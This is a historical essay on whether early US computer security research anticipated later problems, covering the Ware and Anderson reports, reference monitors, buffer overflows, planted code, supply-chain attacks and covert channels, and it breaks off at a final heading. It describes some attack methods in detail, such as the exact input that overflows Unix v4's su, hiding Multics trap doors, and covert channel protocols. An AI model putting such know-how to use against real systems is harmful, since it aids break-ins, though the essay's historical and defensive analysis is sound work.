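# Did early computer security research anticipate the problems that later mattered?

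## What were the first computer security researchers worried about?

Computer security is the practice of keeping people from reading, changing or destroying information on a computer without permission. The research field began in the United States in the late 1960s, when manufacturers started to sell computers that many people could use at once and the armed forces wanted to keep secrets on them. From 1967 until the mid-1980s, a small group of researchers, funded mostly by the US military, tried to work out how someone might attack such a computer and how to build one that would withstand any attack. They wrote down what they expected, often in great detail, so their expectations can be checked against what happened later.

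In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, interviewed Roger Schell, a retired Air Force colonel who had started much of the early work on computer security. Muehlhauser asked whether he knew of any research that began a decade or two before a security problem became pressing. Schell answered "a definite yes", but added that the few cases he knew of were not notable for producing results that anyone used when the problem arrived.

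### Time-sharing and mixed clearances

Early computers mostly ran one job after another. Users handed in punched cards and came back hours later for their printouts. Time-sharing instead let one computer serve many users at once through terminals. It gave each user's program a slice of processing time in turn, switching so quickly that nobody noticed the others. By 1963, the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve up to 24 people over the university's telephone lines, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's history of the field, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

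For this to work, several people's programs and data have to be in the computer's main memory at the same time, with no physical barrier between them. The operating system, which hands out memory and processor time, keeps one user's program out of another's data, with some help from the hardware. Researchers of the period often called it the monitor or the supervisor. At a university, a failure of this protection was mostly a nuisance. Designers took care to stop programs from overwriting each other, but in practice stopping people from reading each other's data was not a major concern.

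The armed forces had to be stricter. The US government classifies its secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and vets people for a matching clearance. It could protect the old machines by locking the computer in a vault and admitting only people with clearance for everything inside. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives two examples of why this stopped being enough. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but the same aircraft and crews occasionally flew secret missions. It wanted to handle both kinds of work on one computer, with some users who had no clearance. At the Pentagon, programmers with Secret clearances were to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. Keeping information of several classifications on one machine, when not all its users may see all of it, became known as multilevel security.

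Businesses took up computer security later, and for other reasons. Ware, one of the field's founders, said in his talk *Security and Privacy in the 80s* (1980) that they began to worry only after a few fires, a few bombings and some cases of sprinkler systems drenching computers.

### Ware and Peters in 1967

In April 1967, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, chaired a session on security at a computer conference in Atlantic City. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) spoke publicly on the subject there, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). Ware's *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967) listed ways that information could leak from a computer system. These included stray radiation from the circuits, taps on the telephone lines, an operator who swaps the monitor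 for a rigged one, a maintenance engineer who rewires the protections, the ribbon in a terminal's printer, and "the ingenious user who skillfully invades the software system". Ware assumed that spies would try to get the information, "at least in principle if not in fact", and he declined to rank the dangers.

He also thought that incentives to break into private files were bound to grow. But he expected the owners of those files to pay only for protection against the threat as they saw it, and probably to accept something much simpler than the military needed.

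Bernard Peters of the NSA, the agency that protects the US government's secret communications and reads other people's, made a harsher assumption, that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". Some computers on the market already stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory, but few people had worried about a program reading outside it, which is what compromises classified material. MacKenzie and Pottinger identify three other points in his talk that shaped later work: the monitor guards the whole system, some authority has to approve it based on evidence, and the critical code should be confined to a few small, well-tested pieces because nobody can gain confidence in a huge program. Peters guessed that a properly designed monitor would cost perhaps 10 percent more than a barely acceptable one, which was optimistic given that no adequate monitor existed.

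### The Ware report

That same year a defence contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a computer it was using for a secret aircraft project, and the Defense Department found it had no policy on the matter. In October 1967 the department set up a task force under Ware. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually known as the Ware report.

The task force worried most about the operating system. Operating systems were too large to test under every condition, and the most serious risk was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes that the designers had never thought of. The danger also depended on what users could do, because someone who can write and run any program has much closer control over the machine, and more ways to attack it, than someone who can only choose from a menu of ready-made queries. The hardest case was therefore the one the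 Airlift Command wanted, in which uncleared people on ordinary telephone lines would share a computer with classified work. The task force thought this "unwise at the present time" and added that security would cost least if designers considered it before they built the hardware and software.

Schell complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that the report listed problems and offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". Lipner gives it more credit, because it told commands like the Airlift Command, with authority, that they could not have what they were asking for. The government kept the report classified until October 1975, so few people outside defence could read it before then.

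### The Anderson panel's argument

Schell, then a major in the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, wanted solutions, so he commissioned a second panel in 1972. James Anderson, a consultant, was its deputy chair and edited its report. Spafford (2007), in the obituary *James P. Anderson*, credits that report with setting the field's research agenda for well over a decade.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) begins with who the attacker is. Security staff had previously assumed that attackers would be outsiders, and used guards, fences and encryption to keep them out. Everyone inside the fence held the top clearance, which eliminated the insider threat "by definition". But once the Air Force gave accounts to people without clearances, the fence no longer kept potential attackers away from the secrets. The panel called this new attacker the malicious user, someone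 with a legitimate account and permission to write programs, who uses those programs to take over the operating system.

In Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), the panel explained why having to survive programs full of bugs had not made time-sharing systems secure. Their designers had prepared for accidents, in which a bug hits a weak spot by chance, but an attacker can keep looking for a weak spot until he finds one.

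The next step in the argument is that nobody can add security to a system after it is built. A defence against a malicious user has to cover every route by which one program might reach another's data, and if the designers did not keep track of those routes, nobody can tell where the controls belong. Repairing the known holes leaves an unknown number of others. The panel noted that every known tiger team, a group hired to break into a system to test it, had succeeded, and that even a failure would not have proved the system secure.

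The panel concluded from this that designers needed a model, a precise statement of what the system must enforce. Designers could use it to identify which parts of the system needed controls, and an inspector could check the finished product against it. Without a model, nobody could know whether a system was secure.

This is a good argument if the goal is to guarantee, as the panel wanted, that no user could ever get at forbidden data, but it is less convincing as a claim about security in general. The panel estimated that breaking into an existing system would cost an attacker less than $3,000, and that breaking into a partly rebuilt one would cost $100,000 or more. A partial rebuild could therefore have been well worth it to anyone content to make attacks expensive rather than impossible.

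No one had caught a spy at work either. The panel admitted that there was no evidence of malicious trap doors (hidden ways past the controls) in the software of the day, only that planting them would be easy. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, later defended this reasoning with the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, which the Germans kept trusting because they had no proof that the British had broken it. He was right that a lack of known break-ins does not show that a system is safe, but it does not show that anyone is attacking the system either. He also reported that people were already citing the lack of evidence as a sign that Air Force security worked.

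### Eight million dollars against a hundred million

The panel's main proposal, a prototype secure system, would cost $8 million over six years, the figure MacKenzie and Pottinger quote. The full plan also included $5.7 million for encryption equipment, secure terminals and a handbook, $4.9 million for stopgaps on existing machines, and nearly $11 million for exploratory research, for a total of about $29.5 million.

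The panel weighed this against a loss of about $100 million a year. The loss was the extra cost of working around insecure computers, not the value of what spies were stealing. Workarounds included buying separate machines for separate jobs, running secret work at night with the terminals disconnected, and vetting everybody to the highest level. The panel estimated that these measures added around 40 percent to the cost of a system. The Air Force was spending roughly $347 million a year on data processing. Without the 40 percent markup, it would have spent about $248 million, a saving of $99 million.

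The panel used its own judgement to choose 40 percent from a range of 10 percent to over 100 percent, and the calculation applies that figure to the entire bill. Even if the figure was four times too high, the savings would have covered the whole research plan in little more than a year. This assumes that the prototype worked and leaves out the cost of replacing the Air Force's machines.

### The reference monitor and the security kernel

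The prototype was to be built around what the panel called a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and their programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Spafford credits Anderson with the invention. In Yost's *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview* (2012), Schell discusses it as his own. Either way, the panel set three requirements:

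1. No program can tamper with the mechanism.
2. Every access goes through it, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The security kernel, a small core of software and the hardware it relies on, does this job underneath the rest of the operating system.

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance runs a program that a colleague wrote, and the program tries to open a Top Secret file. The program cannot access the disk directly, so it has to send a request to the kernel. The kernel identifies the user running the program, looks up the analyst's row and the file's column, finds no permission to read, and refuses. If the file had been Confidential and the analyst had permission to read it, the kernel could have set up a descriptor, a short record of what the program may do with that data, in a place the program cannot alter. The hardware would then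 check each later access against the descriptor. These checks work even if the colleague's program is malicious, and mistakes in the rest of the operating system don't matter much because it has to go through the kernel too.

The computers the Air Force already had fell short of the same requirements. On GCOS, a Honeywell operating system in use at the Pentagon, the hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But a program had to call on GCOS to read or write a file, and most of GCOS ran with that check switched off. If GCOS itself was counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. By comparison, a demonstration kernel that the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering contractor, later built for a small computer had about 1,000 instructions.

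The panel acknowledged that it had left out some protections a reference monitor depends on. The system must know for certain who each user is, and other measures must protect the building and the communication lines. Even with a perfect kernel, someone who logs in with a stolen password can access whatever the password's owner could.

### Who paid

Nearly all the money for early computer security research came from the US defence establishment. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded early time-sharing at MIT, organised Ware's task force and supported ADEPT-50, an operating system for classified work that Weissman described in *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System*. The Air Force paid for the Anderson panel and, from 1972 to 1976, for mathematical models of security, while the NSA funded a separate project at the research institute SRI. IBM announced in the early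 1970s that it would spend $40 million on security over five years, more than the cost of the panel's entire plan, though the panel expected the money to go at first into improving an existing product. Project Guardian was an attempt to carry out the panel's own ideas by rebuilding Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, around a security kernel. Schell assembled its funding from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. According to Lipner, some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully backed the project. By 1976 the funding had collapsed and the Air Force had cancelled Guardian early in its design phase. ARPA kept several other kernel projects going, and in 1981 the Defense Department opened a security centre at the NSA, which later issued the Orange Book, its criteria for rating commercial systems. Most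 of the early research appeared in contract reports that researchers passed to colleagues, so the wider computing world saw little of it, as UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I* explains.

### Four questions

By 1976, then, the researchers had described a threat, argued that it mattered and designed a remedy, and the Air Force still did not have a secure computer. Did they anticipate the problem? It depends on what one means, and a fair judgement of any particular case needs answers to four questions:

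- Did the researchers describe the problem?
- Did they expect it to matter?
- Did they have a remedy that worked?
- Did the people who built and ran computers adopt the remedy in time?

Listing a problem is different from recognizing its importance, getting others to act on it, or solving it. Ware's 1967 list included both the printer ribbon and the hostile programmer without saying which was worse. A long enough list will contain almost anything that later goes wrong, so its author deserves less credit than someone who says which item to worry about. Even a good description can be ignored, at least for a while. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Ware report's proposals seem to have drawn no immediate response. People can also see a problem clearly and still build an inadequate system. ADEPT-50 was designed to protect classified files on a shared machine and was running by the late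 1960s, but a 1969 review sponsored by the Air Force found its risks and limitations too great.

Project Guardian is harder to judge because nobody ever finished its kernel. The kernel may have been a good idea, and the Air Force's decision to stop funding it is not evidence about whether it would have worked.

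## Which later attacks did they describe in advance?

The best evidence that early researchers foresaw later attacks comes from their descriptions of memory errors, where a program writes to memory it shouldn't, and planted code, which someone hides in software before the victim installs it. Both still cause serious break-ins.

The "Computer Security Technology Planning Study", a 1972 panel report edited by Anderson, covered both memory errors and Trojan horses in an appendix that sorted attacks into seven classes, and gave them more weight than most of the others. The panel thought the major weaknesses of operating systems lay in how they handled requests from users' programs, and the memory errors it described arose there. It called the Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly misusing its user's access, "the quintessence of the malicious threat".

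### Unchecked addresses

When a program asks the operating system to do something, such as read a file, it usually supplies the memory addresses where the system should find or put the data. The system should check that those addresses lie inside the user's own area. The panel observed that so many people worked on a typical system that somebody was almost bound to leave out an important check. Its example was a service, in a system then in use, that copied small amounts of data between the user's area and the system's own without properly checking either address. A user could have the service copy his own instructions over part of the operating system and so "seize control of the machine".

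People now quote this passage as an early description of the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input run past the memory set aside for it and overwrite other data or code. The flaw in the passage is closely related but different, because the user supplies a wrong address and nothing overflows. The panel came closer a few pages later, when it described how testers had broken out of a restricted version of the FORTRAN language on a Honeywell computer. The testers needed a way to make the machine treat their data as instructions. One known method was to read a file into an array (a numbered list of values) and keep going past the array's end. This failed only because the machine's operators had removed the commands for handling files. The testers instead filled an array with machine instructions and found a flaw in FORTRAN's GO TO statement that let them jump into it. So the panel knew that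 an overrun could give an attacker control, though it mentioned this in half a sentence and never explained how it would work.

### A buffer overflow from 1973

In 2025 a tape turned up with the only known copy of the fourth edition of Unix, the Bell Labs operating system. Coopersmith (2026), in *Buffer overflow in /bin/su from UNIX v4*, explains that this edition dates from 1973, when Unix had just moved to the new programming language C. One of its programs, su, lets an ordinary user act as root, the administrator with full control of the machine, by typing root's password. sigma star's *Fixing a Buffer Overflow in UNIX v4 Like It’s 1973* (2025) goes through the source code of su, which is under 50 lines long.

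The program sets aside 100 bytes for the password the user types, one character per byte. The next 100 bytes hold root's line from the password file, which contains root's real password in scrambled form. The program scrambles what the user typed and compares the result with root's scrambled password. But the loop that reads the typed characters doesn't count them, so it writes the 101st character into the second area.

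Agricola (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, worked out what an attacker should type. If root's line starts with "root:", memory looks like this:

| Bytes | Before the attacker types | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | empty | abcdefgh |
| 8–99 | empty | filler |
| 100–104 | root: | filler |
| 105–112 | root's real password, scrambled | "abcdefgh", scrambled |
| 113 | : | : |

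The program now scrambles the first eight characters of the input, ignores the rest, and compares the result with bytes 105 to 112. The attacker has just put the matching text there, so the program grants root access. In March 2026 the flaw received an official vulnerability number, GCVE's *CVE-2025-71263* (2026), although hardly anyone outside a few laboratories can be running the software.

In 1972 the Anderson panel described something very close to an overflow that lets an attacker run code of his choice. According to sigma star, people did not yet really know in 1973 that this was possible. That may be true of most Unix programmers, but some Unix users caught on within a few years. In the same email discussion as Agricola, Toomey (2026) quotes a users' newsletter from October 1978 about a break-in that took two days to clean up. An administrator had accidentally left the Unix source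 code readable for about half an hour, and students copied it. They noticed that the login program did not properly check the length of a password, and got in by typing a password of the right length followed by its scrambled form, which is Agricola's trick.

At Bell Labs, nobody worried much about overflows. McIlroy (2026), who worked there, recalls that Dennis Ritchie, the creator of C, once fed a line of a couple of thousand characters to every program in the main directory. Many of them crashed, but the group regarded a crash as an ungraceful way of refusing the input. In McIlroy's account, people recognized the danger only with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the Internet in 1988. Overflows were also far from the only vulnerability. Natalie (2026) remembers that a user could open as many files as the system allowed and then run su, which would fail to open the password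 file, treat this as a serious fault, and give the user root's powers.

### Why Multics had almost none

Multics, the MIT and Honeywell system, was running before Unix existed and had very few buffer overflows. In *Thirty Years Later*, their 2002 retrospective on a security test of Multics, Karger and Schell found essentially none in the published lists of its security problems. They give one reason about the programming language and three about the hardware.

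Multics programmers wrote most of the system in PL/I, a language in which every string has a maximum length. The compiled program enforces that limit when it copies a string, so if someone types 150 characters into a 100-character string, it drops the last 50. In C, a string has no such maximum and continues until a zero byte marks its end. A C program that copies a string without checking its length keeps writing until the input ends.

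The Multics hardware also blocked the execution of anything in an area marked as data, so an attacker who put instructions into a buffer could not easily get the machine to run them. Multics divided memory into segments, and an address past the end of one segment caused an error instead of reaching the next.

The last protection was the direction in which the stack grew. A program's stack holds each routine's working data and its return address, which is where the program resumes when the routine finishes. On most machines the stack grows downward through memory while a buffer fills upward, so an overflow runs into the return address. On Multics both went upward, so an overflow ran into unused space.

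The hardware features would probably not have stopped the attack on su, because it runs no smuggled instructions and only overwrites one piece of data with another. PL/I's string lengths would have stopped it. Multics did have the flaw that the Anderson panel had actually described. Among other holes, Karger and Schell used a routine that failed to check the addresses a user gave it, and they estimated that finding this hole took one hour. Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, says that the routine was obsolete and did nothing useful, but the testers could use it to make the core of the system modify itself. Honeywell's next model, the 6180, checked such addresses in hardware.

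It is hard to say how much of this was foresight about attacks. Multics had security as a goal from the start, but checks on array lengths also help catch ordinary bugs. The Burroughs B5000, a computer from the early 1960s, already marked memory as either code or data and would not execute data. A commenter on *Buffer Overflows and History*, a post on security writer Adam Shostack's blog Shostack + Friends, read the relevant pages of the manual for the B5000's successor, the B5500. The commenter found error checks but no warning that an attacker might use an overflow to take control.

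Unix prevailed even though it had none of these protections. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, attributes this largely to timing, since the industry was moving from central mainframes to small independent machines. The developers of those machines decided that security mattered less on a minicomputer or single-user computer. Karger and Schell think this was a mistake that the Internet later exposed. The processors in ordinary PCs eventually had segments much like those of Multics, but hardly any operating system used them.

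### The 1996 tutorial and after

In November 1996, someone writing as Aleph One published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. It was a guide to attacking programs that copy input into a buffer on the stack without checking the length. The attacker sends input that starts with machine instructions and is long enough to overwrite the return address with one that points back into the buffer. When the routine finishes, the computer jumps to the attacker's instructions and runs them with the program's privileges.

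People disagree about whether this was news. Shostack cites the 1972 passage as proof that people had understood the attack for decades, and believes that defences would have come sooner if they had discussed it openly. A commenter on his post replied that, as far as they could remember, no earlier paper had made clear how easy the attack was or how completely it gave an attacker control of the machine. Shostack had asked readers for an equally clear early account, but they offered only manuals about error checks. The commenter seems to have the better case, because an expert could learn from the 1972 report that such attacks were possible, but even a beginner could carry one out by following the tutorial. The commenter also thought that attacks rose sharply after 1996, which makes it hard to tell whether the tutorial or the attacks prompted the better defences that followed.

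Memory errors are still a problem, and made up about 70 percent of the security flaws Microsoft fixed each year up to 2018. The most effective response has been to write new code in memory-safe languages, which protect all of a program's data in roughly the way PL/I protected strings. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and a program stops if it tries to go past the end of an array. Google began writing much of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in such languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025.

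The panel described the problem, at least in outline, and expected it to matter. But it was looking at the boundary between users' programs and the operating system, and much of the later damage came from ordinary programs that read input from a network. The panel's main proposal, a security kernel, would have kept an overflow in a mail program from taking over the whole machine, but the attacker could still have read everything that the program's user was allowed to read. Length checks and non-executable data would have stopped most of these attacks at the start. Computers had both in the 1960s, but the industry dropped them for about thirty years.

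### An experiment with planted code

Two of the researchers tried planting code themselves, an attack the 1972 report had already described and called the clandestine code change. An attacker could send a computer centre a rigged update that looked official, or intercept a real update and alter it. The update could hide a trap door that opened only when a program supplied a particular number, so that nobody would set it off by accident.

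The Air Force wanted Multics for the Pentagon's mix of Secret and Top Secret work and asked Honeywell to improve its security. Honeywell declined at first, saying Multics was secure enough. Schell and Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant, set out to show that it wasn't. They bought time on MIT's Multics like any other customer and practised first on a second Multics at an Air Force laboratory, where a crash would not expose them. They still crashed the MIT system twice, because someone had to retype their code by hand and made mistakes.

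Once Karger and Schell had broken in, they planted a trap door in a routine deep inside the system. The trap door checked the 72 bits that followed the routine's usual three pieces of information. If these matched a secret key, it let the caller copy any word of the system's memory to any other place. Karger and Schell put the trap door directly into the compiled program, the machine instructions that the computer runs, so a programmer reading the source code would not have seen it. They changed every stored copy and then reset the files' last-modified dates. They estimated that the job took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time, and that it needed no more skill than a recent computer science graduate would have after nine months of programming on Multics.

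Honeywell learned of that trap door in 1973 and removed it before it could reach customers. But Karger and Schell also changed the software for the new 6180 model, again on the development machine at MIT. This change was harmless, but altering one instruction would have turned it into a working trap door. Honeywell shipped it to customers, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon's computer. They hinted at what they had done in their report, published in June 1974, but nobody found the change for roughly another year, until an intensive security audit at General Motors turned up a routine returning an odd error.

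Accounts of the experiment differ. Van Vleck, who worked on Multics, writes that no one ever discovered a back door in any 6180 system. On Multicians, a website where former Multics staff share their memories, Harry Quackenboss, who worked at General Motors, recalls a call asking him to try a certain command. As he remembers it, the planted change only reported that it had altered a protection setting, without altering it. His colleague Fred Zemmin says the change was in source code that General Motors never used to build its system. The accounts are mostly consistent if people found the harmless version, which Van Vleck might reasonably not count as a back door, though Zemmin's detail is hard to reconcile with the story that an audit caught the change in operation. The experiment shows that a manufacturer would unknowingly deliver a stranger's code to the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence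 of how long a trap door in use would have lasted, since nobody was using this one.

For several years afterwards, people at MIT contacted Karger and Schell whenever the system crashed for no obvious reason, in case they had left something behind.

### The compiler that infects itself

A trap door in compiled code disappears when someone recompiles the program from clean source code. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source for this purpose, but Karger and Schell had already thought of a way for a trap door to survive recompilation.

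A compiler is the program that turns source code into machine instructions. An attacker could alter it so that it recognises an important part of the operating system and adds a trap door whenever it compiles that part. Recompiling the operating system would then put the trap door back. Recompiling the compiler would not help either, because the PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the altered copy would have to compile the new one. It could recognise its own source code and insert the alteration again. Karger and Schell did not build this attack, but they guessed that it would cost about five times as much as the ones they had carried out, an expense a foreign intelligence service would hardly notice.

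Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, did build it, and described it when he accepted the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thompson said he had got the idea from an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer find. His version went as follows:

1. He changed the C compiler so that, when it compiled the login program, it added a second password known only to him.
2. He added another change, so that when the compiler compiled itself it would insert both changes into the new copy.
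3. He compiled this altered compiler once, installed it, and deleted the changes from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but every new copy of the compiler still carried the trap door. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect anyone who used untrusted code.

Thompson never released the compiler outside Bell Labs, but he did try it on people there. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself. Its users noticed and tinkered with it until the self-copying stopped working. He is not sure they ever realised what it was.

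### SolarWinds, xz and the package repositories

The 1974 report listed the points at which an attacker could plant code: while programmers write the software, while it is on its way to the customer, and while the customer installs and runs it. It also suggested that an outsider could break into the manufacturer's computers and alter a program while programmers were still working on it.

That is close to what happened to SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, put malware called SUNSPOT on the machines that compiled Orion. When a compilation started, SUNSPOT replaced a source file with an altered version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update in 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it,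 and nobody noticed for about nine months.

In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years making useful contributions and gaining trust in a project that one overworked volunteer had been looking after. Some of the code that activated the backdoor was only in the release files, not in the public source repository, where people were most likely to look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logging in to his test machine was taking half a second too long. Most systems had not installed the new version yet.

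The 1974 report also described an attacker who would write his own updates and mail them to customers on forged stationery. Today an attacker can do the same with a stolen password. Programmers download much of their code from public repositories such as npm, which serves the JavaScript language, and anyone who controls a maintainer's account can publish an update that users will take as genuine. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole login details from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages, more than 500 in all.

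Attackers have tampered with programmers' tools as well. Wheeler notes that in 2015 somebody persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and that it put malicious code into over 4,000 iPhone apps. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the doctored Xcode did not need to copy itself into new compilers. Attackers seem to have had little use for self-copying, the most ingenious version of the idea, presumably because simpler versions work so well.

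Karger and Schell say that all their predictions came true, but some of the matches are loose. Their examples include jokes that programmers hide in products, and viruses that load when a computer starts up, which spread by themselves in a way the 1974 report did not discuss. They also did not foresee that companies would build products from hundreds of components written by strangers. But they were remarkably accurate about who would attack, where the attackers would get in, and how they would hide the attack with a secret key.

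People found each of these backdoors by noticing a small mistake by the attacker. The Multics change returned an odd error, Thompson's compiler grew by a byte, and xz was slow. Nobody knows how many other attackers avoided such mistakes and went unnoticed.

### Checking that a program matches its source

The early researchers were much weaker on remedies than on describing attacks. Karger and Schell suggested recompiling everything, then explained how an attacker could defeat this. They also mentioned that comparing compiled code, bit by bit, with what the compiler should have produced could reveal a trap door, which is roughly the modern solution.

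A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Often they don't, because compilers insert details such as the date and time. If a build is reproducible, several people can compile the source on separate machines and compare their results with what the vendor ships. If an intruder tampers with one build machine, as at SolarWinds, the program it produces won't match the others. This method alone would not have caught the xz attack, because part of the attack was in the official release files, and everyone who compiled those would have got the same compromised program.

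Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reminded Debian developers that the idea of reproducible builds is more than 30 years old. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages, and its developers first held a session on the idea in 2013. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its packages must be reproducible. Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail the test and existing packages that have stopped passing it, although Gevers (2026) of the release team soon added that there would be exceptions. The Reproducible Builds project reports that 35,675 of the 37,469 source packages (95.2 percent) in the next version of Debian are reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Giraud reports that another new service, debaudit, checks the integrity of the source packages themselves. This is closer to the problem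 that xz exposed.

Commercial software is harder to check because customers rarely have the source. The messaging service Telegram does publish its source so that outsiders can compare it with the app on their phones, but Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so people can make the comparison only with a phone that has had Apple's restrictions removed.

Reproducible builds do not solve Thompson's problem, because everyone may be using the same infected compiler. A technique called diverse double-compiling can detect the infection. Henry Spencer, a programmer, had the idea, and Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester starts with a suspect compiler and its source code, which looks clean, and compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result will not match the suspect compiler bit for bit, because the two compilers generate different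 instructions, but it should behave the same way. The tester then uses this result to compile the same source again. The final product should be identical to the suspect compiler if that compiler is uninfected and was made by compiling the source with itself, but it will differ if the suspect compiler contains a self-copying trap door.

An attacker could defeat this method only by corrupting the second compiler in a matching way, and the defender can choose or write that compiler after the attack. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately infected. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

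Few people do this. Wheeler knows of one public use besides his own, on GNU Mes, a small C compiler whose developers want to build an entire operating system from a starting point that people can inspect. They compiled it on three versions of Linux and got identical results, but all three used a version of GCC, so the compilers were less diverse than the method calls for.

The researchers described the problem of planted code, said that it would matter, and demonstrated it on a real product, but they had no remedy that worked. Wheeler's first paper came 31 years after their report, and Debian's rule came 52 years after it. The industry could not have adopted this defence early, as it could have adopted length checks for strings, which were on the market before anyone needed them.

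## Was the work on hidden signalling between programs wasted?

A spy who plants a program inside a secure computer still has to get the secrets out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. A firm might run its payroll through rented tax software. The software has to read the salaries to do its job, so access controls can't block it from seeing them. The confinement problem is how to stop such a program from passing what it reads to its owner. Lampson noted that customers have evidence when a program miscalculates, but usually not when it leaks their data.

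The simplest leaks are easy to block. The program could write the salaries into its owner's files, but the operating system can forbid that. The Bell–LaPadula model, the 1970s mathematical definition of secrecy, forbids such writes. It is harder to block covert channels, in which one program signals to another through something not meant to carry information.

### A file lock and a busy processor

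Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Lampson showed how two programs could use this lock to communicate. They need three files, which I will label here by their jobs: "data", "sent" and "received". To send one bit:

1. The sender opens "data" for a 1 or leaves it closed for a 0, then opens "sent".
2. The receiver keeps trying to open "sent". When the system refuses, it knows that a bit is ready.
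3. The receiver tries to open "data". A refusal means 1 and success means 0. It then opens "received".
4. The sender finds "received" locked and closes "sent". The receiver then closes "received", and they start again.

A file lock can serve as a storage channel because the sender signals through something the system stores, in this case the record of which files are open, without writing out any of the secret. Lampson proposed letting the confined program continue reading from a private copy whenever someone else wanted to write to the file, so that nobody else would find it locked.

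A timing channel uses a clock instead. Suppose two programs share one processor and have agreed on a series of moments. At each one, the sender runs to send a 1 or sleeps to send a 0. The receiver also tries to run, and if it has to wait, it records a 1. Other programs cause errors, but the sender can add redundancy to correct them. Lampson pointed out that the message can get through as long as the sender has some effect on the system, however slight.

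The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes both kinds of channel and gives examples of their speeds. A channel similar to the file lock, in which the sender fills up the system's table of open files, could carry 47.63 bits per second on a hardened version of Unix. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 5.4 seconds to send. Channels that used the processor's schedule ran at 5 to 300 bits per second, so the same key would take between about 0.9 and 51 seconds.

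### Slower, but still leaking

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that MITRE's small demonstration kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. At a meeting there just afterwards, the kernel's designer explained that a program handling secrets could signal to a less trusted one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but it didn't rule out this signalling because the model covered files and the quota wasn't a file.

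Finding covert channels was slow. Tools that traced the flow of information through a design raised many false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, one tool flagged 68 suspicious flows, of which 14 led to covert channels. A more precise search of the hardened Unix took two programmer-years.

Some channels were easy to close. Unix numbered its running programs in order, so a program could start two others and tell from their numbers whether anyone had started another in between. Numbering programs at random closed this channel with almost no drawback. Other channels existed because programs shared memory or a processor, which was the purpose of time-sharing. Designers could close these by giving each security level a fixed portion, but then some portions sat idle while others ran short.

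Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that many practical systems could never be entirely free of covert channels. In their example, an unclassified program asks a secret one to calculate the week's pay and waits for confirmation before resetting everyone's hours to zero. The secret program can signal by delaying the confirmation. If the designers remove the confirmation, the unclassified program may reset the hours before the secret program has calculated the pay.

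The Defense Department therefore settled for limiting how fast covert channels could leak data. The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* called anything above 100 bits per second "high", because many terminals ran at about that speed, and accepted anything below 1 bit per second in most settings. These limits make little sense for short secrets, since a 256-bit key leaks in 4 minutes and 16 seconds at 1 bit per second. The 1993 guide acknowledged this problem, and contrasted encryption keys with a collection of 10,000 satellite images, of which even a channel running at 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2 percent in an hour.

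### Blurred clocks

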